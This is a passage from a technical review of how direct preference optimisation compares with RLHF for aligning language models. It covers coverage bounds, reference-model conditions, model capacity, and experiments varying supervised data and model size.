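Suppose the rewards implied by the DPO policy are too low by the same small amount $s$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Each probability is then the optimal one multiplied by $e^{-s/\beta}$, and the missing probability, $1 - e^{-s/\beta}$, goes to $y_3$. With $s = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is 39% of the policy's output. The difference between the two rewards is still correct, so more comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ would not fix the error. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified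 Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever return such a policy. Song and colleagues prove only that one exists and satisfies their accuracy condition.

The general idea behind the example is coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those that a policy might write. Song and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model and define two versions. Global coverage requires that $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stay below a constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy and every response. Local coverage requires a bound $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If $J$ is the penalised RLHF objective and $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the shortfalls from the best policy are

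$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big).$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one. If it is ten times smaller, DPO needs a squared error a hundred times smaller to have the same guarantee. But these are upper bounds, and for language models the DPO bound is too loose to be useful. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $10^{30}$. The local constant can also be very large. The bounds show which method has the stronger guarantee, but not how much the methods will differ in practice.

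RLHF can work with only local coverage because PPO samples from the policy during training. If the policy begins to write strange responses, the KL penalty applies to them in the next batch. DPO computes log-ratios only for the responses in its dataset, so changes in the policy's probabilities for other responses don't directly affect its loss. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R/\beta$. The scores must be bounded, because RLHF would also fail if the reward model gave $y_3$ an unlimited score. Developers usually bound them by clipping or normalising rewards.

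An SFT model that already writes good responses helps DPO here, because pairs sampled from it constrain the kind of text the final policy will produce. Better preference data can also do this. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the DPO loss has a single minimiser when both the reference model and the process that chooses the pairs give every response a positive probability. A language model automatically meets the first condition, so the ambiguity comes from missing comparisons. A developer could reduce it by collecting more varied pairs, without buying any SFT data.

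Song and colleagues also tried restoring the missing penalty. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to DPO, computed on freshly sampled responses, which need no labels. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a summarisation task, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 50.5%. It still fell short of published PPO results, and the sampling uses up part of the compute that DPO saves.

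Moving probability to unseen responses can help a policy, and it is the only way to improve when the best response appears in no pair. Song and colleagues give an example with a linear model in which DPO correctly moves probability to the unseen best response, because that response shares features with those in the pairs.

### A reference model that ranks pairs wrongly

A different condition concerns how the SFT model ranks the two responses in each pair. Let $\delta_\pi = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$, which is positive when policy $\pi$ makes the preferred response the likelier one. The formula for the optimal policy gives

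$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive for every pair in the data, which means

$$\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward gap is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, so the right-hand side is $-5$. If the SFT model makes the rejected response about 400 times as likely as the preferred one, $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ is $-6$ and the condition fails. The RLHF-optimal policy has $\delta = -1$ and still makes the rejected response 2.7 times as likely. For 200-token responses, an average difference of only 0.03 in log-probability per token is enough to produce a ratio of about 400.

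When the condition fails, Yang and colleagues show that some policies have a lower DPO loss than the reference model yet still favour the rejected response. They warn that training can get stuck among these policies, because the weight on each pair in the DPO gradient, $\sigma(-\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}))$, shrinks as the policy improves. In the example, this weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.35 by the time the two responses are equally likely, which would hardly stop training. With $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = -60$ it would fall to 0.002, so training could get stuck on pairs that the SFT model ranks very badly. This kind of progress also inflates preference accuracy, a common measure. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains that preference accuracy under DPO counts how often the policy has raised the preferred response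 relative to the other, compared with the reference model, so a high score does not establish that the model now writes better responses.

The "only if" in the theorem is open to doubt. The formula for $\delta_{\pi^*}$ holds whatever its sign. If many people label the same pair with Bradley–Terry probabilities, the DPO loss on that pair is lowest exactly at $\delta_{\pi^*}$, even when that value is negative. In that case, DPO and RLHF agree on the pair, but both rank it wrongly. With only one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, but a reward model trained on single labels has the same problem. The condition is probably better read as a test of whether the shared optimum ranks each pair as people do.

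A better SFT model helps on either reading because it raises $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$. A smaller $\beta$ also helps and requires only tuning. Halving $\beta$ in the example moves the threshold to $-10$, and the pair passes. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and does not relate $\delta_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ to an amount of SFT data.

### Why a reward model may be easier to learn

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage is at most part of the explanation. It first proves that learning a reward model and then optimising against it leads to the same policy as training directly on the pairs, if the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and optimisation is perfect. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the policy be able to express the ideal solution. A reward model contains no information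 about human preferences that was absent from the pairs, so learning one first should bring no benefit.

Experiments by Swamy and colleagues contradict this. They trained Pythia models on a summarisation task, using the DPO loss throughout to rule out differences between optimisers. The offline version trained on human preference pairs. The online version trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 responses to each prompt, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Both started from the same SFT model, and the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. Since both versions used the same kind of KL regularisation, Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage explains the whole gap. They also note that HyPO does not close it and that SimPO performs well without a reference model.

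The explanation they favour is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know the right direction at every junction. A language model faces junctions at every token. Its ideal next-token probabilities are

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\right),$$

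where $q^*$ is the reward if $y_t$ ends the response. For earlier tokens, $q^*$ summarises the rewards of all the ways in which the reference model might continue. DPO has to learn $q^*$ from the pairs, and $q^*$ depends on the SFT model as well as on human preferences. A reward model only has to score finished responses.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. If a good reward function is simple, a reward model can learn it from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

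Several results fit this account. Reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO models of the same size trained on the same pairs. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several responses nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size. The gap also nearly vanished in two cases where judging should be no easier than writing. One used two-word summaries, and the other used a reward that counts words shared with a fixed reference summary. However, these experiments cover only summarisation, and the online method was a form of DPO rather than PPO.

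The account predicts that the gap would disappear with unlimited preference pairs, since the data would then determine the policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues saw no sign of this within their dataset, where the gap stayed roughly constant as they changed the number of pairs. They did not vary the SFT data.

### Models that are too small

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which no real model can do. Gopalan and colleagues show what may go wrong as a result, even with unlimited, correctly generated preference data and a reference model that gives every response the same probability.

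The example has three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$ that gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Most of the pairs compare the first response with the third, so DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. At $\theta = 0.5$ the average reward is 0.88, compared with 1 at the start. RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead, and at $\theta = -0.5$ the average is 1.20. The proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model. More pairs in the same proportions would not help DPO here, but a second parameter would let it raise the probabilities of both of the better responses.

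*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to reward models that are too small. A model counts as large enough here if some setting of its weights represents the ideal policy or the true reward. The analysis assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model large enough | Reward model too small |
|---|---|---|
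| **Policy large enough** | DPO and RLHF both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy too small** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win, but they tie if both models can express the same rewards |

The result in the top left cell holds without any condition on how the reference model ranks pairs, which is another reason to doubt the "only if" in Yang and colleagues' theorem. Shi and colleagues tested the other cells with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model, as the theory predicts, although these tests used an online version of DPO.

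The bottom left cell, like Gopalan and colleagues' example, implies that a larger model narrows the gap. Once the policy is large enough, RLHF loses its guaranteed advantage. Shi and colleagues add that $q^*$ is harder to represent than the reward, so a reward model may be large enough at a size where a policy is still too small. This would explain why developers can use small reward models with large policies.

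With limited data, a larger policy can be a disadvantage. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. From $n$ preference pairs, a reward model can reach an error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is of order $d/n$, because $q^*$ mixes in the reference model and depends on all the features. With 1,000 features of which 50 matter, DPO needs about three times as many pairs, ignoring constants. This advantage is proved only for an estimator that limits how many features the reward model may use, which is generally hard to compute. An efficient alternative has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is larger than $d/n$ in the range where they prove DPO's lower bound. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator. In their experiments, though, standard reward models learned better than DPO from 1,000 to 9,000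 pairs, and the advantage grew as the data shrank.

Earlier bounds also suggest that DPO needs more data when the policy is larger. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives error bounds of order $d_P/n$ for DPO and $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ for RLHF, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $d_P$ and $d_R$ are the dimensions of the policy and the reward model. DPO has the smaller bound once $n$ exceeds $d_P^2/d_R$, so doubling the policy's dimension quadruples this threshold if $d_R$ is fixed. These dimensions describe linear models and don't correspond directly to a language model's parameter count.

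Together, the capacity results favour a larger model for DPO when preference data are plentiful and give less reason to use one when data are scarce. None of them gives a size ratio to compare with the worked example, where making the DPO model 1.4 times as large used up the compute saving.

### What RLHF needs from supervised data

RLHF also depends on its starting model. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that training with a KL penalty only reweights responses that the base or SFT model can already produce. Kang assumes that the reward class contains the true reward and that the best response to each prompt beats every alternative by a minimum margin. The number of comparisons needed to identify the best response to within an expected loss of $\epsilon$ is then proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$, while known guarantees for recovering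 the whole optimal policy require a number proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 multiplies the first number by 1.5 and the second by 10. DPO and RLHF are the same procedure in this setting if optimisation is exact and over matching classes, so DPO needs no additional data.

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason SFT might matter even more to reinforcement learning. In its simplified mathematical model, a single-layer network makes a series of $T$ yes-or-no decisions. SFT provides a label for every decision, though some labels are wrong. Reinforcement learning gives a reward only when all $T$ decisions are right, so if each is right with probability $P$, the probability of a reward is $P^T$.

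A network that guesses at random on 12 decisions earns a reward in one attempt in 4,096, so reinforcement learning makes almost no progress at first. If SFT raises accuracy on each decision to 80%, about one attempt in 15 earns a reward. SFT therefore shortens the early plateau, and longer SFT also improves the final accuracy after reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues saw the same plateau in a real language model, OLMo-2 1B, on school mathematics problems. Without SFT, its reward stayed near zero at first, while models with some SFT improved faster.

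This evidence applies most directly to rewards from a fixed rule, such as a check of the final answer. A reward model trained on preferences scores every response, including bad ones, so RLHF is less likely to start with no signal. Patel and colleagues also do not model DPO, so their result cannot show which method needs more SFT.

Their analysis is the only one of these that divides a compute budget between stages. Pretraining takes the largest share. For a given pretrained model, the best share of the fine-tuning budget for SFT grows with that budget, and noisier SFT labels shift compute towards reinforcement learning. Using both stages beats using either alone at every budget they tested. The exact split would change with realistic prices, because their model assumes that an episode of SFT uses as much compute as one of reinforcement learning and that labels are free.

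## Experiments that vary the amount of supervised data

Several experiments measure how much SFT data direct methods need. Most don't train an RLHF model, so they can estimate the direct method's requirement, $n_D(q)$, but not RLHF's, $n_R(q)$. They still give an upper bound on the difference, because the extra data a direct method needs compared with RLHF cannot exceed the total it needs.

### Where more SFT data stops helping

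Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the open base model Llama 3.1 8B on seven portions of UltraChat, ranging from 1% (2,079 examples) to the whole dataset of about 208,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then trained the base model and each of the seven SFT models with eight direct methods on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They scored the results by win rate, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

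All eight methods levelled off at around 10% of UltraChat. Most reached at least 95% of their full-dataset score with 5 to 10% of the data, or roughly 10,000 to 21,000 examples. The best methods won about 28% of comparisons after SFT on the full dataset, while SFT alone won 10.3%. The last 187,000 examples therefore added at most about 1.4 percentage points, which is less than twice the standard error of a single score.

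The study has no RLHF arm, but it allows a worst-case estimate. If PPO could reach the same score with no SFT data, a direct method would need at most about 21,000 extra examples to come within 5% of its own best score. In the worked example, DPO saved enough compute to train on 160,000 examples. If another language model wrote the 21,000 examples, they would cost about \$50, including training, which exceeds only the lowest of the three estimates of DPO's saving (\$18, \$100 and \$1,250). If people wrote them, they would cost at least \$10,000, far more than DPO saves on a single run. The real difference is probably much smaller, because PPO also starts from an SFT model in practice.

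This estimate applies only to scores that a direct method can reach. If DPO stops improving well below PPO's score, more UltraChat conversations won't help it match PPO.

With less than 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than the other methods, including SimPO and ORPO. This is surprising, since SimPO and ORPO don't use the SFT model as a reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the learning rate and $\beta$ for each method from runs that began with the full SFT model. Tuning them separately for the smaller SFT sets might have lowered the levelling-off point further.

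### Dividing a fixed budget

In that experiment, the number of preference pairs stayed the same, but a developer with a fixed labelling budget has to give up one preference pair for every SFT example if the two cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues studied this trade-off in more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. They gave SFT all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the budget and used the rest for DPO. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the tasks were summarisation, helpful answers, precise instructions and school mathematics.

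Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, it was usually better to spend most of the money on preference pairs, often with three pairs for every SFT example. On every task except instruction following, a model trained on 1,250 SFT examples and 3,750 preference pairs did about as well as one trained on 15,000 SFT examples and 5,000 pairs.

KTO showed a similar pattern to DPO. Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated different price ratios, and under most of them it remained better to spend more on pairs after some initial SFT, although SFT became more competitive when its examples were much cheaper. These results are evidence against the idea that a direct method needs a large SFT stage. They don't show that RLHF would need a smaller one, because the team used only offline methods and trained no reward model.

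Wang and colleagues used nearly the same design and tasks, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples, to find out how much the exact split matters. Let $P(r)$ be the score when a share $r$ of the budget goes to SFT. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, they define the near-optimal range as

$$\Big\{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(r') \,\Big\}.$$

If the best split gives 70% accuracy, a tolerance of 10% includes every split that gives at least 63%. With Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the range at this tolerance covered 55 to 75% of all possible splits on most tasks.

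The range also carried over from small models to larger ones. Wang and colleagues tried five splits on the smallest model in a family and took the middle of its near-optimal range. With a tolerance of 5%, that split was also near-optimal for a larger model in 94.3% of cases. Dividing the budget in half was less reliable. For Llama models on the helpfulness task, an even split met the 5% tolerance only 20% of the time, compared with 95% for the split found with the small model. The five search runs with a 1-billion-parameter model took only about as much GPU time as one run with an 8-billion-parameter model.

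The width of the range depends partly on how Wang and colleagues define it. Their percentage tolerance allows a drop from 70% to 63%, which is not small, and it allows a larger drop in points for models with higher peak scores. This contributes to their finding that the range generally widens as models grow. When they used a fixed margin in points instead, the range for Llama 8B on mathematics shrank to a single split. They also left budgets under 5,000 out of the main analysis because the results were noisy, and they trained every model with LoRA.

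The split mattered more when GPU time was fixed than when the number of labels was fixed. DPO took two to three times as much GPU time per example as SFT, close to the ratio of 16 to 6 in the FLOP count. On mathematics, this reduced the 5% range to one split for models of 1 and 3 billion parameters and to 13% of possible splits for those of 8 billion. A developer with plenty of data but little compute therefore has less freedom in choosing the split.

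Wang and colleagues also replaced DPO with GRPO, in the only experiment here that ran online reinforcement learning after many different amounts of SFT. The near-optimal ranges were again wide and transferred between model sizes, with somewhat more noise. This suggests that neither method needs a precisely chosen amount of SFT data. The results don't show which method needs more, because the ranges were analysed separately, without comparing how much SFT each method needed for the same score. The two methods also had different training signals. GRPO trained directly on task scores, such as whether an answer was correct, while DPO had only preference pairs, as standard RLHF would. Wang and colleagues did not test PPO.

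### Training without an SFT stage

Without any SFT data, the results depend strongly on the task. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO applied directly to a base model brought only modest gains in mathematics, even with 10,000 preference pairs. They call this the cold-start problem. Moving less than 10% of the budget to SFT improved performance on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, by 15 to 20%. Instruction following improved more gradually as they added SFT data. KTO also benefited from a small SFT stage on both tasks.

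The team read 50 responses from each of several models to find out what the SFT examples had changed. The base model often gave an answer with no working, although its instructions asked for a step-by-step solution in a set format. DPO alone produced some working but did not teach the exact format. With 10% of the budget spent on SFT, the model followed the format and solved many more problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. Step-by-step solutions are unlikely under a base model that tends to answer in a word or two, and DPO penalises large departures from the reference. A short SFT stage makes such solutions likely, so DPO can improve them without moving far. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, also helped the base model slightly, consistent with this explanation. They add that other researchers have observed a similar cold start with GRPO, so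 the problem isn't limited to direct alignment.

In a repeat of the comparison with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, SFT steadily improved performance at every size. DPO without SFT did little or nothing for the smaller models on any of the four tasks. At 8 billion parameters, it improved summarisation and instruction following once it had enough preference pairs, but it improved mathematics only modestly. A larger model can therefore replace some of the SFT data on tasks that mostly concern style.

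The 1,000 SFT examples in the 10% condition would cost less than \$3 if a language model wrote them and \$500 to \$1,000 if people did. Human-written examples would cost more than two of the three estimates of what DPO saves on one run, though RLHF might need the same examples.

An earlier study, *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2024), found almost the reverse for mathematics. The team trained the base model Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with and without a previous SFT stage on UltraChat. On GSM8K, DPO scored 30.6% with SFT and 36.0% without it, while SFT alone scored 26.8%. IPO's score instead fell from 31.3% with SFT to 19.9% without it.

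The two studies' results probably differ because of how the models were tested. Saeidi and colleagues put five solved problems before each GSM8K question, while Raghavendra and colleagues gave none. Solved examples in the prompt show the model how to set out its answer, which is much of what SFT did in the later study. SFT on general conversations may also have reduced Mistral's mathematical ability, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues used SFT data made from mathematics problems.

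Saeidi and colleagues did find a need for SFT in dialogue. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 10, DPO and IPO without SFT did worse than SFT alone. KTO without SFT did about as well as SFT alone, and so did contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops DPO's reference model and adds an SFT term to the loss. The low learning rate may have put the base model at a disadvantage. Saeidi and colleagues used a peak rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ in all their runs, while Gorbatovski and colleagues used rates at least twelve times higher when they trained methods directly from a base model.

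Gorbatovski and colleagues used runs with Llama 3.1 8B to argue for giving ORPO a separate SFT stage. In this part of the study, they used only UltraFeedback and took the preferred response from each pair as the SFT data, so the extra stage added no new examples.

| Training on UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 6.7% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% |
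| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

Adding an SFT stage did not help while the SFT term stayed in the ORPO loss, so the improvement came from doing SFT and preference optimization one after the other. The one-stage runs did best after two passes over the pairs. Because ORPO has no reference model, those passes take $24NT$ per pair by the earlier count, while one pass of SFT on the preferred responses and one of ORPO take $18NT$. The better result therefore needed a separate SFT stage but no more data or compute.

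### Extra SFT under DPO and PPO

The experiment closest to the claim is in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which gave extra SFT data to both DPO and PPO. The team first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. They then used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 comparisons in which experts labelled each response as safe or unsafe and judged which response was safer and which was more helpful. The team counted the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and otherwise the safer one.

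The model trained with DPO from the Alpaca model gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time. The team suspected a distribution shift, because the Alpaca responses differed from those in SafeRLHF. They fine-tuned the Alpaca model on the safe responses in SafeRLHF and ran DPO again from the new model. They also ran PPO from both models. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a separate scoring model and are relative to Beaver, a model released with the SafeRLHF work.

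| Training after SFT on Alpaca | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| SFT on safe responses, then PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The safety results fit the claim. PPO was almost perfectly safe without the extra SFT, while DPO improved by 16.4 points with it but still fell far short. On this measure, DPO needed more SFT data than PPO, and more than it received.

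The extra SFT improved helpfulness, unlike safety, at least as much for PPO as for DPO, raising PPO's score by 2.78 and DPO's by 2.57. PPO's safety rate had little room to rise, so it is a poor measure of how much PPO gains from SFT. A developer who wanted the most helpful model would have reason to pay for the extra stage with either method.

Filtering the preference pairs improved DPO's safety more than the extra SFT did. When both responses in a pair are unsafe, the label only marks the less harmful one, and DPO learns to favour one unsafe response over another without seeing a safe answer to that prompt. PPO can avoid this because its reward model can learn from other prompts that safe answers score well, and the policy can then find one by sampling. Removing pairs with two unsafe responses raised DPO's safety rate by 9 points and made the model much more helpful.

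The next filter removed pairs in which both responses were safe, leaving only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, which were labelled for safety. The safety rate rose by another 15 points, but helpfulness fell from 2.46 to −2.86 because the discarded pairs were the only ones labelled for helpfulness. PPO without any filtering or extra SFT was both safer and more helpful than this version of DPO.

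Neither change required new labels, because the SFT examples were responses already in SafeRLHF and the filters used the dataset's existing safety labels. The team also tried the opposite remedy for the mismatch, which was to generate new responses with the SFT model and label them for DPO. A later section covers that experiment.

The experiment compares only two SFT models, and the second was trained on both more data and a different kind of data. A third model, trained on the same number of additional examples from Alpaca, would have separated the effect of quantity from the effect of kind. Without it, the result can't show that DPO needed more SFT data rather than different data.

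### The amount of SFT data and its match to the pairs

The paper's explanation is that the responses did not match, and other experiments suggest that the choice of responses matters more than their number. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained in the large SFT stage of the Tulu 3 project. This model won 12.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. They then collected five responses to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a reward model.

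When the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the preferred response from the second-worst to the best raised DPO's win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best one, changing the quality of the rejected response moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%. Most surprisingly, another round of plain SFT on the best responses reached 35.8%. These roughly 42,000 better-chosen examples nearly tripled the model's score, even though it had already been trained on a great deal of SFT data.

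Pan and colleagues also derive a case in which DPO almost reduces to SFT. The preferred responses stay fixed, and the current policy writes the rejected ones during training. When $\beta$ is small, the weight on each pair in the DPO gradient is close to one half, so

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]\Big).$$

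The second expectation is zero because it equals the gradient of the sum of the policy's probabilities over all responses, and that sum is always 1. This leaves the SFT gradient on the preferred responses. The next term in the approximation adds a KL penalty. In the paper's test on UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached 37.6%, against 35.8% for SFT on the same responses.

The equivalence does not hold for ordinary DPO on every task. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the extra SFT left the score almost unchanged at 74.1%, while DPO with the best and worst responses raised it from 74.3% to 77.4%. Ordinary DPO also did better than SFT on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The study shows which data help DPO, but it did not test RLHF, so it cannot show whether PPO would depend less on those data.

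A rough comparison between two experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues supports the same conclusion. ORPO scored 24.1% after SFT on the preferred responses from UltraFeedback. It scored about 28% after SFT on all of UltraChat, but about 3.5 points of that came from tuning $\beta$, which the first experiment left at 1. Without that tuning, the 208,000 conversations in UltraChat would have given ORPO little advantage over the 61,000 responses it already had in its preference data.

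If how well the supervised data matches the preference data matters more than how much of it there is, the extra cost of DPO may be small. A developer can fine-tune on the preferred response in each pair without paying for new labels, as Rafailov and colleagues did when they had no SFT model. In the worked example, one pass of this fine-tuning uses three eighths of the compute that DPO saves over PPO with one pass, and less than an eighth of what it saves over PPO with four.

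This works only if the preferred responses are good. Many datasets pair two mediocre answers and mark the better one, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that DPO gains much less from such pairs. A developer with such data may have to buy better responses, which would cost as much as any other SFT examples. SFT on suitable responses would probably improve an RLHF model too, as it did for PPO's helpfulness on SafeRLHF, so only part of that expense would reduce DPO's cost advantage.

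## Experiments that vary the size of the model

Showing that a direct method needs a larger model than RLHF would require running both methods at several model sizes. Most experiments that vary model size used only direct methods. These experiments can still show whether smaller models gain less from direct alignment and whether larger models need less supervised data.

### The first comparison across sizes

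Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia base models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama base models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on the same mixture of three public preference datasets. They applied DPO, a version of SLiC, conditional SFT and a simplified PPO to each. Conditional SFT labels every training response as good or bad, then prompts the trained model for a good one. The simplified PPO gave each preferred response a reward of +1 and each rejected response −1, instead of sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the SFT target responses, so a win rate of 50% means the answers were about as good as the targets.

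In models of up to 7 billion parameters, alignment brought almost no improvement over SFT alone. DPO and the simplified PPO did significantly better than the other two methods only at 13 billion parameters and above. Only the two larger Llama models reached 50%, and only with DPO or the simplified PPO.

At face value, this puts the minimum size for useful direct alignment between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected larger gains from stronger base models and from SFT data that differed more from the preference data. Their SFT targets were a subset of the preferred responses, so the SFT stage had already taught the models much of what the preference pairs contained. The simplified PPO also differs too much from RLHF to show how RLHF would have performed at the same sizes.

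At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO was the only method tested that did about as well without SFT as after it. DPO still needed SFT at both sizes. Without it, the DPO models wrote much longer answers and sometimes invented whole conversations. When both methods were used without SFT, KTO significantly outperformed DPO on the Llama models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two did not differ significantly on any Pythia model.

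The KTO result suggests that a larger model can replace some SFT data, though training it takes more compute. Without SFT on the same data first, KTO needs an estimate of the KL divergence, which adds one pass through the policy and one through the reference model for each response. Based on the earlier operation counts, with the worked example's 200,000 SFT examples and 60,000 pairs, KTO alone on a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 24% more training compute than SFT and KTO on a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model also costs nearly twice as much to serve. Skipping SFT saved no labels in this experiment, because the SFT targets were already in the preference data. But a developer who would otherwise have to pay at least \$100,000 for 200,000 human demonstrations might save money by using the larger model.

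### Over-optimisation at three sizes

Small models may also gain less because direct methods over-optimise them sooner. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After SFT on summaries of Reddit posts, they trained each model on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model and method, since a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

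As the KL divergence grew, win rates generally rose and then fell. The 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference model at the same $\beta$, and its summaries began to worsen almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to this decline, and with IPO it showed little or none. Both larger models did much better than the smallest one.

The team fitted these curves with a formula from earlier work on RLHF:

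$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, used as a proxy for true quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. $R$ peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 55 if $a/b$ is 3 and about 148 if it is 3.5, so a modest increase in $a/b$ lets the KL divergence grow much larger before quality declines. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the results don't clearly favor the formula over that alternative.

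With loose constraints, most runs reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Stopping there would cut the DPO stage in the worked example from $7.68\times10^{18}$ to $1.92\times10^{18}$ FLOPs, although finding the stopping point takes extra evaluation. The smaller models also relied more on length, since a regression on length alone explained more of the variation in their log-ratios than in those of the larger models. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features of the preference data.

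These results cast some doubt on the threshold in the KTO experiments. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same settings at every size, including a $\beta$ of 0.1 for DPO, and trained KTO at DPO's default learning rate. They later recommended a rate ten times higher for KTO at 8 billion parameters, and lower rates for smaller models. Tuning each size separately might have produced gains below 13 billion parameters.

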